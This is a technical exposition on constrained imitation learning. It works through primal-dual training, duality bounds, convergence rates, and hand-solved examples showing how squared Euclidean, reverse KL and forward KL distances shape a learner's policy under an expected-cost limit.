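We can solve the robot's case by hand. With a limit of 1.5 and squared Euclidean distance, the closest policy to the expert leaves with probability 17/27, or about 0.63, instead of 0.5. Its expected cost is exactly 1.5, and the Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit is about 0.143.

Suppose that η is 1, the price starts at zero and the robot adapts fully to each new price before the next update. The price then rises to 0.032, 0.057 and 0.076, and approaches 0.143 from below. Meanwhile, the robot's expected cost falls from 1.82 towards the limit of 1.5 but stays above it. The method can therefore violate the limit throughout training, even when training goes well.

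At the solution, every policy earns the same combined reward, about −0.05 per step. Training a new robot on the final reward function alone could therefore produce any policy.

### Strong duality and the strictly feasible policy

The loop relies on strong duality, which means that the order of the two choices makes no difference:

max over policies of min over μ of L = min over μ of max over policies of L

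A standard result for convex problems then gives a multiplier μ* at which the best attainable value of L equals the best value under the cost limit. The result carries over to the parameters θ because Ying and colleagues assume that the policies can come arbitrarily close to every point in Λ. The problem in θ therefore has the same optimal value as the convex problem in λ, even if it is not itself convex.

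Their proof uses Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets the limit with room to spare. Call its occupancy measure λ̃ and its slack ξ, so that its adjusted cost is at most −ξ. Writing λ* for the solution, they get

μ* ≤ [dist(λ̃, λ_e) − dist(λ*, λ_e)] / ξ

For the robot, the policy of always leaving at once has a slack of 0.05. The bound is 0.26, and the actual value is 0.143. The cap in step 4 comes from a slightly looser version of this bound.

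As the limit approaches the robot's lowest possible expected cost, which is 1, the slack shrinks and the upper bound on μ* rises. If the limit is exactly 1, only one policy meets it and there is no slack. Duality would still hold, since the limit is linear and squared Euclidean distance is finite everywhere, but μ* would have no upper bound and could be any value above about 0.37.

Ying and colleagues consider a strictly feasible policy easy to find from prior knowledge. This is true in many tasks, because doing nothing is often safe. But such a policy may be far from the expert, which would raise the bound on the Lagrange multiplier.

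### Convergence rates

General results for problems that are not convex in the policy's parameters guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. Ying and colleagues prove a stronger result by returning to λ. Since L is concave in λ, moving a fraction q of the way from the current λ to the best one closes at least a fraction q of the gap in L. If a small change in θ can produce that move, a gradient step does nearly as well.

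Leaving out constants, the error after T steps is a sum of four terms:

1/(qT) + q + η/q + 1/(ηT)

The first comes from the gap at the start, and the second from the curved relation between θ and λ. The third arises because the multiplier μ changes while the policy is still adapting to it. The last comes from the update to μ, which accumulates the violation. If μ starts at zero and stays below its cap, it is at least η times the total violation so far, so the average violation is at most μ/(ηT).

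A larger η shrinks the last term but enlarges the third. The best compromise is q = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3), which gives an average error of order T^(−1/3). If the distance is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, its curvature cancels the second term. Then q can stay constant, and setting η = T^(−1/2) improves the rate to T^(−1/2). At this rate, reducing the error bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps instead of 1,000.

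Squared Euclidean distance is strongly convex, but the unsquared distance is not, and its kink at λ_e violates the smoothness assumption of both theorems. The KL divergences can have infinite gradients, so the theorems apply to them only after smoothing.

A designer cannot use the rates to decide how long to train, because one term in the T^(−1/3) bound grows like 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is a factor of a million when γ is 0.9.

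The assumption about θ is also more restrictive than it looks. It requires that, near any θ, parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one, and that a single constant bound how far θ has to move for a given change in λ. A softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, which Ying and colleagues say satisfies this, does so only if the designer fixes one parameter in each state and the parameters stay within a bounded range. If no parameter is fixed, adding the same small number to all the parameters of a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the correspondence is not one to one. The range must be bounded because θ has to move further and further for the same change in λ as the probability of an action approaches zero. A neural network with more parameters than Λ has dimensions also fails the one-to-one condition.

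### What an average over iterates guarantees

Both rates apply to an average over all the policies the loop has produced. To measure the violation, Ying and colleagues add up the adjusted costs and count the total only if it is positive, so policies below the limit can offset policies that exceed it.

Suppose half of the robot's policies leave at once and have an expected cost of 1, while the other half leave with probability 4/9 and have an expected cost of 2. With a limit of 1.5, the average violation is zero, even though half of the policies exceed the limit. A designer who picks one policy at random and deploys it permanently has a 50% chance of choosing one that exceeds the limit.

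The agent can use the guarantee by drawing a new policy at random at the start of each run, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The mixture's expected cost equals the policies' average cost, here 1.5. Because distance is convex, the mixture's distance from the expert is at most the policies' average distance. The two robot policies are at squared distances of 0.0150 and 0.0007 from the expert, which average 0.0079, while their mixture is at 0.0023.

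A single policy can achieve the same result. To find it, we average the occupancy measures and divide each entry by the total for its state, as in the first section. For the two robot policies, this gives a probability of leaving of 17/27, which is the exact solution. Averaging the two probabilities of leaving would instead give 13/18, or about 0.72, and the robot would behave differently.

A large neural network has no table of occupancies to divide, so the designer has to store many policies and sample from them. A guarantee for the last policy would be more convenient, and Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) prove one for ordinary rewards in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, up to an error that depends on how well the policy class fits the problem. They damp the loop by adding an entropy term and a quadratic term as regularisers. *Last-Iterate Convergence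 for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses an entropy term with an ordinary reward. Ying and colleagues leave last-iterate guarantees for general objectives, which include imitation, to future work.

### A margin that removes the average violation

To remove the remaining violation, Ying and colleagues train the learner on a slightly stricter limit:

Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a) ≤ −δ

The pessimistic margin δ is set to the bound on the average violation of this stricter problem, so the learner meets the original limit on average even if its violation reaches that bound. The margin shrinks at the same rate as the error, so the convergence rate for the distance is unchanged.

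The stricter limit worsens imitation only slightly. If a share δ/ξ of the strictly feasible policy is mixed into the best policy under the original limit, the mixture meets the stricter limit, because the strictly feasible policy has slack ξ. By convexity, the distance from the expert grows by at most δ/ξ of the gap between the two policies' distances. For the robot, a margin of 0.01 lowers the limit on total cost from 1.5 to 1.4, and a mixture that gives a one-fifth share to the policy of always leaving at once meets it.

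The margin must be smaller than the slack ξ, which rules out short training runs. The formula for δ also contains constants that a designer would rarely know, such as the bound on how far θ must move, so in practice the designer would have to guess a margin and check the resulting policy.

Since only the average violation is zero, the theorem still allows costly policies during training. For tasks in which training itself must respect the limit, Ying and colleagues point to a different method that adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. Applied to imitation, it would maximise

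−dist(λ, λ_e) + β log(−Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a))

where β is a small positive weight. The barrier acts like a price equal to β divided by the remaining slack, so the price grows without bound as the policy gets close to the limit. The learner must start from a policy that meets the limit, and it can never take a step large enough to cross it.

### Learning from sampled runs

The first version of the algorithm assumes the learner can compute its occupancy measure exactly, but in most tasks the learner has to estimate it from runs. The 2024 algorithm collects one run per step, and the theorem sets the length of each run at about 44 actions for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 steps. Such a run visits at most 44 state-action pairs, so alone it gives an occupancy of zero for nearly every pair.

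The algorithm therefore keeps a running estimate of the occupancy measure. At each step, it uses the new run to estimate the occupancy measures of the current and previous policies, reweighting the run for the previous policy by how likely that policy was to produce it. The difference between these two estimates is an estimate of the change in the occupancy measure, and much of the noise cancels because both come from the same run. The algorithm adds this difference to the running estimate, then moves the result part of the way towards the new run's estimate for the current policy. It estimates the policy gradient in a similar way.

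The squared Euclidean pseudo-reward, 2(λ_e − λ), is linear in λ, so an unbiased estimate of λ gives an unbiased pseudo-reward. The two KL pseudo-rewards do not have this property, and they are undefined where the estimate of λ is zero and λ_e is not.

With sampling, the average error and violation shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes roughly 16 times as much data. Strong convexity no longer improves the rate.

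### The experiments do not test imitation under a cost limit

In the experiments of the 2024 version, the agent maximises a reward under a limit on its distance from a reference behaviour. The imitation problem minimises that distance, so the experiments do not test it.

The agent moves on grids of 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 cells. It loses 0.2 points per step and gains 100 for reaching the opposite corner. Its occupancy measure must stay within a set distance of one computed from a demonstration, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. Using the running estimate led to faster learning and higher returns than using only the latest run. Averaging 100 runs per step also helped, but only slightly, and it required 100 times as much data.

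For the larger grid, Ying and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings and reported the 12 best, so the curves show the method's performance after tuning. The plotted ranges also combine results for different distance limits.

These experiments do use much of the same method, since the learner's reward includes the gradient of a distance and a penalty weight that changes with the constraint violation. The two problems are also closely related. If cost is the negative of reward, then for each feasible cost limit that the expert breaks, there is a distance limit that gives the same solution. But a designer who sets only the distance limit does not know in advance what the cost will be, and the experiments do not measure how well the algorithm keeps to a separate cost limit while imitating.

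### Other solvers

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the occupancy measure λ as the unknown, as in linear programming. They assign a Lagrange multiplier to each cost limit and each Bellman flow constraint, then update λ and the multipliers from sampled transitions. For an error of ε, their method needs a number of samples that grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for Ying and colleagues' method. However, it assumes a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state from any state and action on request, which a robot learning in the real world does not have.

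Their approach has a complication that policy-based methods avoid. During the calculation, λ may satisfy the flow constraints only approximately, so there may be no policy with exactly that occupancy measure. The policy computed from λ can then exceed the cost limit even if λ satisfies it. Bai and colleagues use a conservative margin, like δ above, and need an additional theorem to show that the zero-violation result also holds for the policy.

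They mention imitation learning as an application but test the algorithm on a queueing system. Ying and colleagues object that such methods cannot handle large state spaces because they need an entry for every state-action pair. Their own sampled algorithm does not need these entries for the policy, but it still keeps an estimate of λ.

Operator splitting is another option when the transition probabilities are available. It breaks a convex problem into simpler parts and alternates between them. For squared Euclidean distance, one part could find the nearest point in Λ and the other the nearest point that satisfies the cost limit. Corrections would then bring the two points into agreement.

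When several agents learn together, the guarantees are weaker. Ying and colleagues cite a scalable primal-dual algorithm for this setting that converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best joint policy.

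## The same cost limit under three distances: two worked examples

Ying and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the designer. Two problems small enough to solve by hand show how that choice changes the policy under the same cost limit.

### Three routes

A driver chooses once among three routes, and then the run ends. The costly route has a cost of 1, the middle route 0.5 and the free route 0. The expert takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. The limit on expected cost is 0.4.

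The learner makes only one choice, so the occupancy measure λ is just the list of the three route probabilities. Under any of the distances, the solution has an expected cost of exactly 0.4. If its expected cost were lower, the policy could move slightly closer to the expert without breaking the limit. A learner that takes the costly route with probability x must therefore take the middle route with probability 0.8 − 2x and the free route with probability x + 0.2. These probabilities add up to one and give an expected cost of x + (0.4 − x) = 0.4, so the solutions under different distances can differ only in x.

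The solution needs two Lagrange multipliers: the price μ per unit of cost, and a second multiplier ν that makes the probabilities add up to one. For every route that the learner uses, the solution satisfies

slope + μc + ν = 0

where the slope is the derivative of the distance with respect to that route's probability (the pseudo-reward with its sign reversed).

### Squared Euclidean distance: subtract

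The slope is 2(λ − λ_e). Adding the condition over the three routes gives ν = −0.5μ, since 0.5 is the plain average of the three costs. The condition then becomes

λ = λ_e − (μ/2)(c − 0.5)

The learner starts from the expert's probabilities and subtracts an amount proportional to the centred cost, which is 0.5 for the costly route, 0 for the middle route and −0.5 for the free route. This lowers the expected cost by μ/4. It has to fall by 0.35, so μ is 1.4, and the probabilities are

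- costly: 0.60 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25
- middle: 0.30 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.30
- free: 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45

The expected cost is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40.

### Reverse KL: multiply

The slope is log(λ/λ_e) + 1, which gives

λ = λ_e exp(−μc) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. The learner multiplies each of the expert's probabilities by a factor that shrinks exponentially with cost. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive the same form for a learner that also maximises a reward.

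Write y for exp(−μ/2). Before division by Z, the three values are 0.6y², 0.3y and 0.1. For the expected cost to be 0.4, we need

0.6y² + 0.15y = 0.4 × (0.6y² + 0.3y + 0.1)

or 36y² + 3y − 4 = 0. The positive root is y ≈ 0.2943, so μ ≈ 2.447. The three values are then 0.0520, 0.0883 and 0.1000, with a total of 0.2402, and the probabilities are about 0.216, 0.367 and 0.416. The expected cost is 0.216 + 0.184 = 0.400.

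### Forward KL: divide

The slope is −λ_e/λ, which gives λ = λ_e/(ν + μc). Multiplying the condition by λ and adding over the routes gives ν = 1 − 0.4μ, so

λ = λ_e / (1 + μ(c − 0.4))

The learner divides each of the expert's probabilities by a linear function of cost. Setting the expected cost to 0.4 gives 12μ² + 65μ − 175 = 0, whose positive root is μ ≈ 1.973. The three denominators are then 2.184, 1.197 and 0.211, and the learner's probabilities are about 0.275, 0.251 and 0.475. The expected cost is 0.275 + 0.125 = 0.400.

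A result in Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, provides a separate check. They study the smallest forward KL between a given distribution and any distribution with a required mean, and they credit the one-dimensional formula to Honda and Takemura. For the three routes, it says that the smallest forward KL equals the largest value of

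0.6 log(1 + 0.6μ) + 0.3 log(1 + 0.1μ) + 0.1 log(1 − 0.4μ)

The maximum is 0.367, at μ ≈ 1.973, and it equals the forward KL of the policy above. The last logarithm limits μ to 2.5, which matters below.

With many routes, none of these equations is quadratic, but they are still easy to solve. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a planning method called Monte-Carlo tree search. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximates a policy of the dividing form, with estimated value in place of negative cost. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) computes that policy with Newton's method, which always converges if it starts on the correct side of the solution.

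Papers differ on which KL divergence they call "forward" and which "reverse". *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) derives both the exponential and the dividing form from a single Lagrangian, but uses "reverse KL" for the divergence called forward KL here.

### Why the three answers differ

The table measures each solution with all three distances.

| Solution under | Costly | Middle | Free | Squared Euclidean | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
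|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.450 | **0.245** | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| Reverse KL | 0.216 | 0.367 | 0.416 | 0.252 | **0.448** | 0.409 |
| Forward KL | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.480 | **0.367** |

Each solution is the best of the three under the distance it minimizes, but the other two are only slightly worse, so a designer who chose a different distance in this example would lose little.

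The two KL solutions differ because, as *f-GAIL* (2020) notes, forward KL weights the gap by the expert's probabilities and reverse KL by the learner's. Forward KL heavily penalizes cutting back on something the expert does often, so the learner takes the costly route more often than under reverse KL and offsets the added cost by also taking the free route more often. Reverse KL heavily penalizes doing something often that the expert does rarely, so the learner takes the free route less often and uses the middle route more, which the expert took 30% of the time.

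The differences grow as the limit gets tighter. At a limit of 0.1, the learner takes the costly route 6.7% of the time under forward KL, 2.1% under reverse KL and never under squared Euclidean distance. The subtraction used for squared Euclidean distance brings the probability of that route to zero at a limit of 0.15. Below that limit, the formula would give a negative probability, so the learner drops the route and splits its time between the other two. Forward KL divides by a finite number and reverse KL multiplies by an exponential, and neither operation can turn a positive probability into zero. Belousov and Peters trace this to the slope of the two KL divergences, which is infinite at zero probability.

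With an unrestricted policy, the reverse KL solution keeps all three routes. Reverse KL is usually described as "mode-seeking", meaning that the learner copies only one of the expert's habits, but this happens when the policy is too limited to reproduce the expert's whole mixture.

Under squared Euclidean distance, the closest policy also depends partly on how finely the designer divides up the states and actions, which isn't true of the KL divergences. Suppose someone redraws the map so that the free route becomes two free routes, each of which the expert takes 5% of the time, with no change in the driving itself. Under either KL divergence, the learner splits its old probability for the free route equally between the two, and everything else stays the same. Under squared Euclidean distance, the probability of the costly route rises from 0.25 to 0.28, because spreading a deviation over more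 entries makes the sum of squares smaller.

### When the three distances agree

If the limit is at least 0.75, the expert's policy meets it, and the solution under all three distances is to copy the expert. This requires that the learner can match the expert exactly. If it can't, the three distances may give different solutions even without a cost limit.

The three distances also give the same answer when the cost limit fully determines the learner's behaviour. With two routes of cost 1 and 0, a learner whose expected cost is 0.4 must take the first route 40% of the time, whatever the distance. The same is true of the robot in the hall. Its behaviour depends only on the probability of leaving, so the answer of 17/27 from the last section holds for all three distances.

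When the limit is slightly below the expert's cost, the two KL divergences give nearly the same probabilities, but squared Euclidean distance gives different ones. At a limit of 0.7, the probabilities are (0.535, 0.330, 0.135) under reverse KL, (0.537, 0.325, 0.137) under forward KL, and (0.550, 0.300, 0.150) under squared Euclidean distance. Reverse KL multiplies the expert's probabilities and forward KL divides them, which have nearly the same effect when the correction is small. Both change a route's probability in proportion to how often the expert takes it, while squared Euclidean distance subtracts an amount regardless of how often the expert takes the route.

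### A route the expert never takes

Now let the expert take the costly route 70% of the time, the middle route 30% and the free route never. Its expected cost is 0.85, and the limit is still 0.4.

Under reverse KL, the problem has no finite solution. Any probability on the free route makes the divergence infinite, and a policy that never uses that route has an expected cost of at least 0.5, which is over the limit. Every policy within the limit is therefore infinitely far from the expert, even the perfectly safe one that always takes the free route.

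Squared Euclidean distance does not have this problem. The cost has to fall by 0.45 instead of 0.35, so the learner moves 0.45 from the costly route to the free one. The result is again (0.25, 0.30, 0.45), because the new expert differs from the old one only by a shift of 0.1 from the free route to the costly one, and the larger correction cancels that shift.

Forward KL also has a solution, but the dividing formula gives 0/0 for the free route. That route adds nothing to the divergence, since the expert never takes it, so its slope is zero. The condition slope + μc + ν = 0 then requires ν = 0. Since ν = 1 − 0.4μ, the price is 2.5, the ceiling from Shekhar and Agrawal's formula. The other two probabilities are

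- costly: 0.7 / 2.5 = 0.28
- middle: 0.3 / (2.5 × 0.5) = 0.24

The free route takes the remaining 0.48, and the expected cost is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

Forward KL therefore allows new behaviour, but only cost matters in choosing among new routes. If there were several zero-cost routes that the expert never took, any way of dividing the 0.48 probability among them would be equally good, and a new route with a cost of 0.1 would get none.

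A distance that squares the differences can still rule out routes the expert never takes. Pearson's χ² divergence, considered by Belousov and Peters and by Latham and Moharrami, divides each squared difference by the expert's probability. For the first expert, who takes all three routes, its solution is (0.133, 0.533, 0.333), even further from the free route than the reverse KL solution. For the second expert, that probability can be zero, so the divergence divides by zero and the problem has no finite solution.

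### Smoothing gives an answer that depends on the smoothing

A common way around the infinite values is to add a small constant τ to every entry. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, smooth their version of reverse KL in this way, because their method needs an objective with bounded slopes:

Σ (λ + τ) log( (λ + τ) / (λ_e + τ) )

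For the expert who never takes the free route, τ = 0.01 gives the policy (0.089, 0.622, 0.289), and τ = 0.001 gives (0.019, 0.761, 0.219). As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches (0, 0.8, 0.2), which takes the free route only as often as the cost limit requires and the middle route the rest of the time.

The choice of τ therefore changes how the learner drives, even if a designer regards it as a numerical safeguard. In this example, the learner takes the costly route 9% or 2% of the time, depending on τ. Latham and Moharrami mention another option, restricting the problem to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. They give no guarantees for the excluded actions, and here the restriction would leave no policy within the limit.

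### A path with a forbidden state

In the second problem, an expert walks along a path from s1 to s10 and spends one step in each state. The designer forbids s5, which amounts to a cost of 1 for each visit and a limit of zero.

The learner can avoid s5 in only two ways. It can walk to s4, arriving at step 4, and wait there until the end. Or it can leave the path after s2, pass through seven new states and rejoin the path at s10 for the last step. Every permitted policy is therefore determined by its probability p of taking the detour.

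The comparison uses no discounting. It measures the average share of the ten steps spent in each state, which *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) calls the average state distribution.

| State | Expert | Waiting | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 each |
| s3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| s5 to s9 | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
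| s10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Seven detour states | 0 | 0 | 0.1 each |

Minimizing reverse KL always leads to waiting. If the learner waits, the first three states contribute nothing to the divergence, and s4 contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.36. If the probability p of taking the detour is above zero, the learner can reach states the expert never visits, so the divergence is infinite.

For squared Euclidean distance, we add up the squared differences as a function of p:

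- s3: 0.01p²
- s4: (0.6 − 0.7p)²
- s5 to s9: 0.05
- s10: 0.01(1 − p)²
- detour states: 0.07p²

The total squared distance is 0.58p² − 0.86p + 0.42, which is smallest at p = 0.86/1.16, or about 0.74. The learner therefore takes the detour in about 74% of its runs and waits in the other 26%. The squared distance is then 0.101, compared with 0.14 for always taking the detour and 0.42 for always waiting.

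Forward KL is infinite for every permitted policy, because the expert spends a tenth of its time in s5 and the learner is not allowed to enter it. Forward KL therefore cannot rank the policies that respect the limit. If the designer lets the learner enter s5 in 1% of its runs, forward KL becomes finite. The policy that minimizes it follows the expert's path in that 1%, takes the detour in about 33% and waits in about 66%. The detour is now worth taking because it reaches s10 and forward KL doesn't penalize visits to the seven new states.

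The results also depend on comparing states alone. The expert never waits at s4, so comparing state-action pairs would make reverse KL infinite for waiting as well as for the detour. Neither KL divergence could then rank any of the permitted policies. Squared Euclidean distance would still have a solution, but the best p would rise to 0.83.

### Safe behaviour that the expert never showed

In both problems, the support of the expert's behaviour affects which safe policies are possible. Reverse KL allows the learner to do only things the expert did. Forward KL allows new things but requires the learner to do everything the expert did at least some of the time, which is impossible if the cost limit forbids any of it. Squared Euclidean distance imposes neither restriction.

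Waiting on the path is safe, but it is useless if the goal is to reach s10. None of the distances accounts for this, because they compare behaviour without inferring the expert's goal. Squared Euclidean distance leads to the detour mainly because waiting puts 70% of the time in one state, and squaring gives one large difference more weight than many small ones.

Much of the literature on imitation nevertheless recommends reverse KL. Ke and colleagues describe an expert who steers around a tree, going left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half. If the learner's policy is too simple to represent two separate routes, it can cover both sides only by also covering the tree. Forward KL favours a policy that covers both, because the divergence is infinite if the policy misses one side and nothing explicitly penalises hitting the tree. Under reverse KL, the learner picks one side.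 *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also describes forward KL's averaging as potentially dangerous. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that reverse KL compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's in the states the learner visits, which helps when the learner has drifted away from the demonstrations.

These arguments are about learners with no cost limit. If hitting the tree has a cost, a strict enough limit rules out the policy that hits it, whatever the distance. But the limit protects only against hazards the designer has listed. Suppose one of the seven detour states is at the edge of a cliff and nobody has given it a cost. A learner using squared Euclidean distance goes there in 74% of its runs and still meets the limit, while one using reverse KL never goes there, because the expert never did. The choice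 of distance therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the list of costs more than the expert's habits.

A designer who wants the protection of reverse KL can still make the detour available to the learner by having the expert demonstrate it. The learner then takes the detour in 9% of its runs if the expert takes it in 1%, and in 45% if the expert takes it in 10%.

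## Few demonstrations, many states and limited policies

In both problems of the last section, the learner had the expert's exact occupancy measure λ_e and could carry out any policy. In practice, the learner estimates λ_e from a limited number of demonstrations, and its policy may be too simple to copy the expert.

### Pairs missing from the demonstrations

The usual estimate of λ_e is the discounted share of recorded steps spent on each state-action pair. A pair that the expert rarely uses may not appear in the recordings, and its estimate is then zero. For example, the first driver in the three-route problem takes the free route 10% of the time, so there is a 12% chance that none of 20 recorded trips uses it. The learner is then in the same position as with the second driver, who never takes that route. Under reverse KL, the problem has no finite solution with this estimate, although it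 has one with the true λ_e.

More data makes this less likely but doesn't remove the difficulty. Ke and colleagues point out that no finite sample determines the expert's support unless the designer assumes something about the expert. When a pair is missing from the sample, the expert may never produce it or may just not have produced it yet.

Forward KL still works when pairs are missing from the demonstrations because it averages over what the expert did. If we compare whole runs instead of occupancy measures, the transition probabilities of the learner and the expert cancel, leaving the log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the expert's recorded actions. Maximising this is behavioural cloning. Reverse KL over whole runs simplifies in the same way, but it averages over the states the learner visits, so computing it requires asking the expert what they would do in those states.

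Some other divergences stay finite when pairs are missing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each behaviour with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. The α-divergences, which *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses to train language models, run continuously from forward KL to reverse KL and are finite strictly between the two. However, both kinds still have unbounded slopes, which supply the pseudo-rewards. *MaD-RL* (2026) therefore smooths the Jensen–Shannon divergence as well as reverse KL.

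### What smoothing costs

The smoothed reverse KL of Lin and colleagues, from the last section, adds a constant τ to every entry of both occupancy measures. Its slope with respect to one entry is log((λ+τ)/(λ_e+τ)) + 1. Since λ and λ_e lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most (1+τ)/τ, and the slope is at most

G = 1 + log( (1+τ)/τ )

The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 1/(λ+τ). It is at most L = 1/τ, which Lin and colleagues call the smoothness.

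A smaller τ raises G, the bound on the slope, much less than it raises L, the bound on the curvature. Reducing τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises G from 5.6 to 10.2 and L from 100 to 10,000. For squared Euclidean distance, both bounds are 2. The number of runs that Lin and colleagues' algorithm needs in their most general setting includes a term proportional to L², so this reduction in τ multiplies that term by 10,000.

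A larger τ makes learning easier but weakens the reason for using reverse KL, because the learner can spend time on a pair the expert never used with almost no penalty, as long as that share of its time is small compared with τ.

Ke and colleagues suggest adding random noise to both behaviours, which has a similar effect. They also suggest using what the designer knows. For example, if the expert evidently avoids obstacles, a penalty for hitting them can replace part of the divergence that the data cannot determine. An expected-cost limit uses this knowledge more directly, because the designer sets the permitted cost instead of the size of the penalty.

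### Strong convexity and smoothness

A distance is smooth if its curvature has an upper bound, and strongly convex if its curvature has a lower bound above zero. All the distances here are sums with one term per pair, so checking the curvature of a single term is enough.

| Distance | Least curvature | Greatest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | No bound |
| Reverse KL, smoothed | 1/(1+τ) | 1/τ |
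| Forward KL | 0 | No bound |
| Forward KL, smoothed | τ/(1+τ)² | (1+τ)/τ² |

Forward KL has zero curvature on state-action pairs that the expert never uses, so the learner in the last section could divide its time among several new zero-cost routes in any proportion. With a strongly convex distance, there is always a single best occupancy measure.

With smoothing, both KL divergences qualify for the faster rate that Ying and colleagues prove for strongly convex distances, but the constant in that rate grows with the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. This ratio is 1 for squared Euclidean distance. At τ = 0.01, it is 101 for reverse KL and about a million for forward KL. The error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps, so if the constant grows in proportion to the ratio, reverse KL needs roughly 10,000 times as many steps as squared Euclidean distance for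 the same guarantee. The learner also has to take smaller steps, because the policy's step size in the theorems is the inverse of the smoothness.

These are worst-case bounds, and a learner may do much better in practice. Still, they show that smoothing doesn't make the KL divergences as easy to minimise as squared Euclidean distance.

### Euclidean distance fades in large spaces

Squared Euclidean distance has a different weakness, which appears when behaviour spreads over many pairs. Suppose the expert divides its time equally among 10,000 state-action pairs, and the learner divides its time equally among 10,000 others. They have nothing in common, yet their Euclidean distance is

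√(20,000 × 0.0001²) ≈ 0.014

Two behaviours that each stay on a different single pair are 1.41 apart. In general, two behaviours spread uniformly over separate sets of N pairs are √(2/N) apart, so the distance shrinks towards zero as N grows, even though the behaviours have no pairs in common.

A designer can easily misjudge how strict a distance limit is. In their 2022 paper, Ying and colleagues tested a learner on a plane divided into 200 by 200 cells, with five actions in each, and required it to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 of a demonstration. Two behaviours that are each spread evenly over 50 cell-action pairs meet this requirement even if they have no pairs in common. The learner did choose the better-matching of two high-reward routes, but the 0.2 limit gives little indication of how closely it had to follow the demonstration.

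Sampling noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the learner estimates the expert's behaviour from 100 independently recorded pairs, all different. The estimate gives each of these pairs a share of 0.01 and every other pair zero. The expert's true behaviour is at a distance of 0.0995 from this estimate, only 1% closer than the behaviour that has nothing in common with the expert's, which is at 0.1005.

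KL divergence compares ratios, so it does not fade in this way. If a learner spends 1% of its time like the expert and the rest on other pairs, the forward KL is log 100, or about 4.6, whether there are ten pairs or ten million. Smoothing brings the problem back, though. For the two separate uniform behaviours, the smoothed reverse KL is

log( 1 + 1/(Nτ) )

With N = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, this is about 0.01. To keep the two behaviours clearly apart, τ has to be well below 1/N, which pushes the smoothness bound well above 10,000. Comparing feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng did, avoids this dependence on N but misses any difference that the features leave out.

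### How much cost a small distance allows

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the basic reason to match occupancy measures is that policies with close occupancy measures earn similar long-term rewards. The same is true of costs, so a learner close enough to a safe expert may not need a cost limit, but the distance has to be very small.

Let every step cost between 0 and 1. The learner's average cost per step exceeds the expert's by Σ c(s,a)(λ(s,a) − λ_e(s,a)). This gap is largest when the cost is 1 wherever the learner spends more time than the expert and 0 everywhere else. It then equals half the sum of the absolute differences between λ and λ_e, which is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by KL divergence in either direction:

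cost gap per step ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses the same inequality to limit how far the probability of any outcome can be from its target.

A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of √0.01 = 0.1 in average cost per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost is 100 times the average per step, so the learner's total can exceed the expert's by up to 10. To guarantee a difference of at most 1, the KL divergence would have to be at most 0.0002.

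The bound is nearly exact when the expert incurs a cost about half the time. If the expert spends 50% of its discounted time in unsafe states and the learner spends 60%, the reverse KL can be as low as 0.0201. When the expert is safer, the same divergence allows a smaller increase in cost, but the learner's cost can still be several times the expert's. An expert that spends 1% of its discounted time in unsafe states has a total cost of 1, while a learner's total cost can reach 3.6 at a reverse KL of 0.02 and 4.4 at a forward KL of 0.02.

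Forward and reverse KL differ most when the expert is never unsafe. Any finite reverse KL then guarantees that the learner is never unsafe either, because it cannot do anything the expert never does. A forward KL of 0.02 allows the learner to be unsafe 2% of the time, for a total cost of about 2. Smoothing removes the reverse KL guarantee.

For Euclidean distance, we can subtract ½ from every cost without changing the gap, since λ and λ_e both add up to one. Each adjusted cost is then at most ½ in size, so with N pairs in total

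cost gap per step ≤ (√N / 2) · ‖λ − λ_e‖

For the two uniform behaviours on 20,000 pairs, the bound is 70.7 × 0.01414 = 1, the largest gap possible. The gap reaches this bound when the expert's 10,000 pairs all cost 0 and the learner's all cost 1. The total costs are then 0 and 100, although the behaviours are only 0.014 apart.

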